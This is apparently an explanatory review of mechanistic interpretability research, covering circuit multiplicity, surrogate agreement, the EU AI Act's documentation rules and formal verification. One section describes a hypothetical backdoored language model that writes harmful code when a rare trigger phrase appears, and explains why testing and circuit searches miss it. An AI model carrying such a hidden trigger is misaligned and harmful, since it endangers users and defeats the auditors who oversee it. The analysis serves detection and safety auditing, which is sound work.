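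In each case, all the circuits contain s and at least two (or at least one, depending on the case) of p, q and r, and this claim describes both stages. The strict core misses it because a list of edges can't express it. The unanimity rule still allows the claim if someone thinks to check it, but with thousands of edges it is hard to know which combinations to check.

A majority core that works is another good circuit, but that doesn't show that the network needs every edge in it, since an edge that appears in the circuits for three conditions is missing from the circuits for the other two. However, those circuits are only approximate. In every model but the smallest, each recovers at least 80% of the network's accuracy, so adding a missing edge might bring some of them closer to the network.

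The majority core for the copying task varies somewhat by condition, so it also isn't a single circuit. In the largest model, the cores for two conditions overlap by 0.66 on average. In a second, cleaner test, the models had to choose between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. For each round of five circuits, a single set of edges, those found in at least three of the circuits, recovered on average between 99.6% and 103.8% of the circuits' accuracy, depending on the model. The strict core again did much worse.

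### Every subset of 12 neurons

Yavuz avoided incomplete searches by testing all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons selected for each two-step question. A subset "flips" the answer if overwriting its neurons makes the model rank the intermediate answer ("Simba") above the right one ("Scar"). The smallest subset that flipped the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model.

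Across the three models, the full group of neurons could flip the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip it, so no neuron is in every subset that works. In the other 11, any two working subsets share at least one neuron, but there may still be no single neuron in all of them. For example, any two of the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} share a neuron, but no neuron is in all three.

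The single-ablation argument applies here too. The claim that every flipping subset contains a particular neuron is false if overwriting the other 11 neurons still flips the answer. Checking all 12 neurons this way takes 12 tests, instead of the 4,096 needed to test every subset.

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the gap between the raw scores of the right answer and the intermediate one. The flipping subsets were disjoint in 13 of 15 cases with a gap below 4, compared with 4 of 13 cases with a larger gap. Yavuz calls this exploratory because the cut-off of 4 came from the results for one of the models, Qwen3-1.7B. The comparison also mixes models and questions, and Qwen3-1.7B had the fewest cases with disjoint subsets and the largest gaps.

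Arithmetic may explain much of the link. If the neurons' effects added up exactly, two disjoint subsets could each close the gap only if the whole group's effect were more than twice the gap. A group with a given effect is more likely to meet this condition when the gap is small. The effects did roughly add up, although a subset's effect was on average somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' separate effects. So low confidence doesn't necessarily mean the model has more independent mechanisms.

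The counts also depend on which 12 neurons Yavuz selected. A model might have another flipping group among its other neurons even when all the working subsets of these 12 overlap.

### Why the studies find different amounts of overlap

Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for circuits that differ, using a penalty on overlap. They reported a pair of accurate circuits that overlapped by 4.1% with the penalty, and a pair that overlapped by 18.5% without it. (Two random circuits as large as the pair found with the penalty would overlap by about 1.9%.) They warn that someone who had tried only a few random seeds could mistake an overlap of around 20% for a sign of a stable method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used no such penalty, so its strict cores probably contain edges that a deliberate search could avoid.

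The type of ablation matters at least as much. When Chen and colleagues ran ACDC with shuffled attention heads and replaced the values of removed edges with those from a similar sentence, the edges found in every circuit made up about half of an average circuit. When they used zeros instead, at the same threshold, the average circuit had 2,195 edges, and only 302, about a seventh, were in every circuit.

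When the components outside a circuit are set to zero, the circuit has to supply even the information that similar sentences share, and there may be many ways to do so. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found its circuits and cores using values from similar inputs instead. When the study replaced these values with zeros, the circuits for the three largest models were right less than 1% of the time. So its majority core isn't a self-sufficient circuit like the ones Chen and colleagues looked for.

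The tests also differ in strictness. For the John-and-Mary task, a circuit only has to score one name above another. For the copying task, it has to rank the target above every other word in the vocabulary, and ACDC looks for circuits that reproduce all the network's probabilities. Fewer circuits normally pass a stricter test, so those that pass can have more in common. But the earlier comparison of objectives for Edge Pruning showed that an objective can also produce agreement by influencing which circuits the search finds.

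Circuits can share components without sharing the edges between them. In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core alone is right 12% of the time. Keeping every outgoing edge of the components where the core's edges start raises this to 97%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls this inflation, because it restores edges that ACDC had removed. That objection is fair if the claim is about edges, but the result also shows that these shared components are nearly enough for the task when all their outputs are available.

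Overlap in components can be misleading when circuits contain most of the network. Chen and colleagues' pair of circuits that shares 4.1% of edges also shares 64% of components. But one circuit contains 68% of all components and the other 73%, so random selections of the same sizes would overlap by about 54%.

### Whether different circuits work in the same way

Circuits with different edges might still carry out the same computation. To test this, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* took the edges that appeared in only one condition and added them to the strict core. These edges raised accuracy in their own condition by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, and the average gain in the other conditions was 81–97% as large. Edges that did something special for one condition, such as rare words, would have helped mainly in that condition. Adding the same number of random edges raised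 accuracy by only one to three points.

To check that its method could detect a real difference, the study also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first word of the prompt. They had to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the copying rule relied on attention heads and the table on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The similar gains in the copying task are therefore good evidence that the network doesn't use a separate mechanism for each frequency range.

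It is less clear that the individual circuits are functionally the same. In every model but the smallest, two circuits agreed, meaning both were right or both were wrong, on 78–93% of examples. But two circuits with independent errors would agree on 79% of examples if each were right 88% of the time, and on 92% if each were right 96% of the time, so the observed agreement is about what one would expect from accuracy alone. The circuits may therefore perform equally well on average but fail on different examples, and a claim about a particular output could be true of one circuit and false of another.

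Another test in the study swapped the network's internal state at the last word between inputs from different frequency ranges. In the four larger models, the output followed the input that the swapped state came from at least 94% of the time. This shows that the network represents the target similarly for rare and common words. But the test used the full network, so it doesn't compare the computations of two circuits.

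The network may also contain either several independent pathways or one diffuse pathway that different searches sample differently. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits coexist and are active in normal use. If the circuits were independent, like the two nodes in the two-pathway network, removing one should leave the other working. But when Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit of their 4.1% pair, the network was right only 46% of the time, even though it still had 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. Either the second circuit can't work without the 96 edges it shares with the first, or the rest of the network interferes with it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* says more cautiously that only experiments that ablate several circuits would provide specific evidence of independent pathways.

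Changing the form of a task can make more difference than changing the frequency of its words. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and found a circuit for each variant. They tested whether each circuit remained faithful on another variant of the same task. Of 136 pairs, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. When only one circuit transfers, it may contain everything required for the other variant, plus something extra.

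A core circuit that works for several kinds of input may also combine different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with questions about which object was in which box, and found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on the arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. Circuits found for either task alone did badly on the other, and nearly all of the mixed circuit's edges came from those two circuits. It therefore helps to test each kind of input separately, as Chen and colleagues did with the two name orders.

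Different circuits sometimes give similar summaries because the summary omits their differences. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to construct steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. For two behaviours, two circuits from different samples of examples had edge overlaps of 0.77 and 0.58, but their vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. The paper attributes this to averaging over many features, which makes the exact choice of edges unimportant. The similarity supports using the vectors for steering, but is little evidence of which edges the network uses.

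A common core can also be too general to explain the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected the highest-scoring 10% of components separately for each of 1,000 examples of a task, across six tasks and five models. With their main scoring method, a median of 89% of the components selected for an example were also selected in at least half of the examples, and an average of 38.5% were selected in every example. For individual neurons, by contrast, a median of only 4% recurred in half of the examples, and almost none recurred in 85%.

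But the components that recurred within a task mostly recurred in other tasks too. Removing a task's own core reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's core. Many of the shared components were MLPs that the models seem to need for almost everything. The neurons that did recur were much more specific to their task.

The scoring method also affected the core more than the task did. When Li and Subramani scored the components with a second method, the two methods' cores for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average. Cores that the first method found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average.

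## Whether shared claims can support safety conclusions

Agreement among surrogates contributes something different to each kind of safety claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, along with the assumptions behind it. A simpler division is enough for deciding whether an AI system is safe to approve: claims about how it usually behaves, claims about what causes a known behaviour, and claims that a dangerous behaviour or hidden mechanism is absent.

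### Typical behaviour and known causes

Claims about typical behaviour, such as "the network approves about 60% of applicants", are the easiest to support. One closely matching surrogate is enough to bound the approval rate if future applicants resemble the tested ones, and agreement with other surrogates doesn't improve the guarantee. Anyone who can run the network can also count its approvals directly.

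Agreement is more useful for claims about causes. Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives out customers' addresses and an engineer wants to know which parts of the network are responsible. With only one circuit, the engineer can't tell which of its parts an equally faithful circuit could lack. Comparing several circuits leaves fewer parts to consider. But removing a part that all the circuits contain may not stop the behaviour, as happened with the edges shared by Chen and colleagues' circuits. The engineer therefore has to remove the suspected parts from the full network and check whether the chatbot still gives out addresses.

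### A behaviour on one input in a million

Claims of absence are much harder to support. Suppose a language model behaves normally except that it writes harmful code when a request contains a certain phrase, which appears in one request in a million. A surrogate that always behaves normally could match the model on 99.9999% of requests. It would be accurate enough for most purposes but would miss the harmful code.

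Random testing is also likely to miss the behaviour. The probability that 100,000 random requests don't include the phrase is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$$

A tester would need about three million requests for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, but a system that handles ten million requests a day would write harmful code about ten times a day. An attacker who knows the phrase can use it every time, so the behaviour's frequency in ordinary use is a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

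Looking for agreement among surrogates doesn't solve this problem. Let h be a surrogate that behaves normally, and let h′ be the same surrogate except that it misbehaves on a share p of inputs. If d is the share of inputs on which a surrogate and the network g disagree, then

$$d(h', g) \le d(h, g) + p$$

When p is one in a million, h′ is nearly always within the tolerance if h is. If the surrogate family includes functions like h′, some good surrogates misbehave whether or not the network does, so the unanimity rule supports no conclusion about misbehaviour. If the family has no such functions, none of the good surrogates misbehave, again whether or not the network does.

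Most families of simple surrogates are of the second sort, since a short tree has too few questions to include one about a single rare phrase. Even when there is room for that question, a tree algorithm may leave it out. A common setting penalizes each leaf as much as an error on 2% of the data points, so the penalty for a leaf that corrects one input in a million is 20,000 times the gain in accuracy.

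The exception is a family that includes the network and has a tolerance below one in a million. All its surrogates can lack the behaviour, and if they do, the network lacks it too. But to show with 95% confidence that a surrogate's mismatch is this low, a researcher must test about three million random inputs without finding a disagreement. That many tests would probably have revealed the behaviour anyway.

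Hidden mechanisms raise the same difficulty. If a component is inactive on every test prompt, removing it doesn't change the outputs on those prompts, so a search for small circuits will discard it. Every circuit the search finds may therefore lack a component that controls the network's output on some other prompt.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Inputs that are rare during testing may become common later, for instance when customers start using a system in a new language. Several studies have checked whether simplified versions of a network still match it on unfamiliar inputs.

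*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types. It then compressed the vectors that one attention head compares to as few as four dimensions. On bracket patterns from the training data, the compressed model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the compressed model often gave different answers.

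Another simplification made the attention head read only the position it weighted most. This version did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training, so someone who studied it would have overestimated the original. In a safety test, this kind of error would make a network look more reliable than it is. The study used small models and simplified one component at a time, and it suggests that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger errors.

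These failures may occur because simplification tends to keep the strongest signals in a network and drop the weak ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned to identify an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions along which the network's internal activity varied most, it could still identify the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four directions. If every surrogate in a study keeps only the strongest signals, they will all leave out the same weak ones.

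Circuits can fail on inputs that differ only slightly from the tested ones. Rai and colleagues gave a language model a list of objects in boxes and asked what was in one of the boxes. The circuit for questions about the first object on the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. The certificates from Anani and colleagues don't rule out such failures, because they cover small changes to the examples used to find a circuit, not the circuit's faithfulness on new inputs.

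Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied SAEs and transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. They tested both on recent web pages, financial filings, and prompts meant to make a model state falsehoods. On such text, the network's activity varies along different directions from those the SAE learned during training. The researchers measured the distance between the two sets of directions and proved that the resulting extra error grows roughly with its square.

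They also propose a repair that rotates the SAE's dictionary towards the new directions and then refits it, without changing which latents are active. For one prompt where GPT-2 predicted "American", they scored how much the three most important latents favoured nationality words over other words. The score was −0.55 before the repair and +1.39 after it. A researcher using the original dictionary would thus have concluded that these latents worked against the predicted word.

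The repair takes less than three seconds on the smaller models, but it needs about 2,000 samples of the network's activity on the new kind of text. No one can collect these samples for an undiscovered trigger.

As Lim and colleagues note, Google DeepMind's safety researchers reported in 2025 that SAE features did worse on unfamiliar inputs than baselines that didn't use them, and the researchers gave SAE research a lower priority.

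### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act may soon give companies a reason to present interpretability results to regulators. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the contents. *Explanation Multiplicity* quotes two of the items from the text as amended in July 2026: "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs. The Act also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role.

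None of the quoted passages mentions circuits or surrogates, so a provider might be able to comply by submitting ordinary design documents. A provider could also submit a circuit as evidence of how the system works, and *Explanation Multiplicity* examines that case.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. EUR-Lex lists the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026, as in force. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline, the requirements will apply to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover from 2 August 2028. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows the EU's harmonised standards. The only such standard published by October 2026 covers quality management, so none yet specifies how consistent an explanation has to be.

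### One network, nine statements

*Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026) tested whether two competent analysts who study the same network with the same software would file the same statement about it. The network was GPT-2 and the behaviour was the John-and-Mary task. The study varied seven choices:

- the objective used to search for the circuit
- the ablation method
- the type of altered sentence that supplies replacement values
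- the measure used to evaluate the circuit
- the threshold for accepting it
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

Every option came from a published implementation, and the author registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment. The plan had 18,480 combinations of options, but one of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that passed the threshold, and 8,279 did not.

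A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement for the technical documentation. The main version of the statement gives the layers where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size (sparse, moderate or distributed). All nine possible statements occurred.

Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41.1% of the circuits, and the second most common, "late layers, sparse", for 28.5%. The two contradict each other about where in the network the behaviour comes from. The study proposes that a provider should file a statement only if a minimum share of defensible analyses supports it, and considers minimums of 80%, 90% and 95%. No version of the statements reached 80%. Even the simplest version, with only two possible answers, reached 73%. The unanimity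 rule would therefore allow no statement about either the layers or the size.

Standardising one of the seven choices doesn't help much. The measure used to evaluate the circuit had the largest effect, but 59.4% of pairs still differ when it is fixed. Circuit size matters more, and it ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges depending on how many passed the threshold. When the statement mentions only layers and only circuits of the same size are compared, 27.1% of pairs still differ, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. The search methods therefore do find something real, but analysts who used them would still often name different parts of the network.

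The study covers one small model and one task. The author planned a repeat on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared. The 73.2% disagreement figure also includes circuits that were not equally faithful. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing between the two names. One of the four evaluation measures accepted nearly every circuit, while the others rejected 63–78%, so circuits that passed the lenient measure make up more than half of the total. An auditor who required a close match to the network would exclude many of these circuits, and the remaining ones might agree more.

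The study also disputes the conclusion of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that structurally different circuits can be functionally interchangeable. Pairs of the study's own circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but their accuracy alone would produce nearly all of this agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

The two studies conflict less than this suggests, because the agreement among the Pythia circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* was also close to the level expected from their accuracy. The better evidence for a shared mechanism came from adding one condition's edges to the strict core, and *Explanation Multiplicity* didn't run that test. It also varied the method of analysis, while the Pythia study used one method and varied the words. Circuits might therefore use the same general mechanism and still make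 different mistakes. This matters to someone who wants to know why a system refused their application, because a circuit that is accurate on average may not reproduce that refusal.

### Caution and its costs

These results are a good reason to report only the properties that all equally faithful surrogates share. An analyst who tried one combination of settings might have told a regulator that the behaviour comes from the early layers, while an analyst who tried a different combination might have said it comes from the late layers. An analyst who compared all the combinations would have made neither claim.

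A disagreement also shows where more testing would help. If some good surrogates of a lender's network penalise part-time work and others don't, the auditor can test the network on pairs of invented applicants who differ only in working hours.

Caution matters more when mistakes are more harmful. Suppose that wrongly declaring a system safe would be 1,000 times as bad as having to run another round of tests, and that those tests would reveal the problem. Testing again is then worthwhile if the probability that the system is unsafe is above 0.1%. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of a shared error, a claim that three surrogates agreed on still had a 16% chance of being false. If that claim were that the system is safe, another round of tests would be justified.

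Leaving out disputed claims can hide a danger. Suppose one of 20 equally faithful surrogates refuses everyone from a particular town. "The network refuses people from this town" isn't a shared claim, and neither is "the network treats this town like any other". A report limited to shared claims would therefore not mention the town, and a reader might assume there was no problem. If even one of the surrogates shows a possible danger, the report should list it as an open question.

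Saying too little causes other problems. A regulator has to approve or refuse the system, and a report with almost no claims doesn't help them decide. Shared claims can also be too weak to use, as in the loan example.

Searching for every good surrogate also takes time that the auditor could spend testing the network. A claim that holds for only one surrogate may still be worth testing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses, from its statistical requirements. The unanimity rule could make the same exception, as long as nobody presents the hypotheses as findings.

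### Testing the claim on the network

The obvious way to test a claim about a cause is to ablate the proposed cause in the full network. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) did this with circuits that language models use to answer questions from a supplied passage. The researchers found the circuits with one set of questions, then ablated the circuits' connections while the models answered questions from other data sets. Accuracy dropped sharply, and by more than when they ablated random circuits. This is better evidence about the cause than agreement among circuits would be, because it shows the effect on the network itself, using questions that played no part in finding the circuits.

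An ablation experiment still covers only the inputs that someone tries. Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs, because it proves a statement about every input in a region. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied it to circuits in image classifiers. They join the network and its circuit into one larger network that feeds the same image to both. A verifier, which is a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs, then checks whether

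$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within a distance } r \text{ of a given image}$$

where f_C(z) is the circuit's output, f_G(z) is the network's, and δ is the tolerance.

Hadad and colleagues found circuits for four image tasks by removing components one at a time and checking only sample images. Depending on the task, 9.5–46.5% of these circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. When they required a proof before removing each component, all the circuits stayed within it and were only slightly larger, averaging about 16 neurons instead of 13 for handwritten digits. But finding a verified circuit took between three and 50 minutes, compared with less than a second for one checked only on samples.

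The method can also test a circuit when the components outside it take any values they could have for inputs in a region, instead of zeros or averages. Of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation, 33–63% passed.

Hadad and colleagues can prove claims about all faithful circuits without listing them, provided that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Under this condition, if removing components a and b makes the network fail the faithfulness test, every faithful circuit must contain a or b. Ordinary ablation tests on GPT-2 don't meet the condition.

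Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds for a stricter test that combines the two guarantees above. Their proof requires that any values the network's parts can take separately can also occur together. This requirement is demanding, and the two-pathway network doesn't meet it, because nodes A and B always copy the same input and so A is never 1 while B is 0.

Verification could also support a claim of absence. Suppose a verifier proves that, for every input in the region, a circuit's score for a dangerous output is within 0.1 of the network's score and is at most 0.3. Then the network's score never exceeds 0.4 in that region, even on rare inputs. This conclusion requires only one verified circuit, whether or not other circuits agree. If the network is small enough, the verifier can check its score directly, without a circuit.

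Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, and their own experiments used small image classifiers. The proof also covers only a specified region of inputs, which in their experiments consisted of slightly altered versions of known images. An equivalent proof for a language model might cover small changes to known requests, but it wouldn't cover a trigger phrase that appears in none of them.
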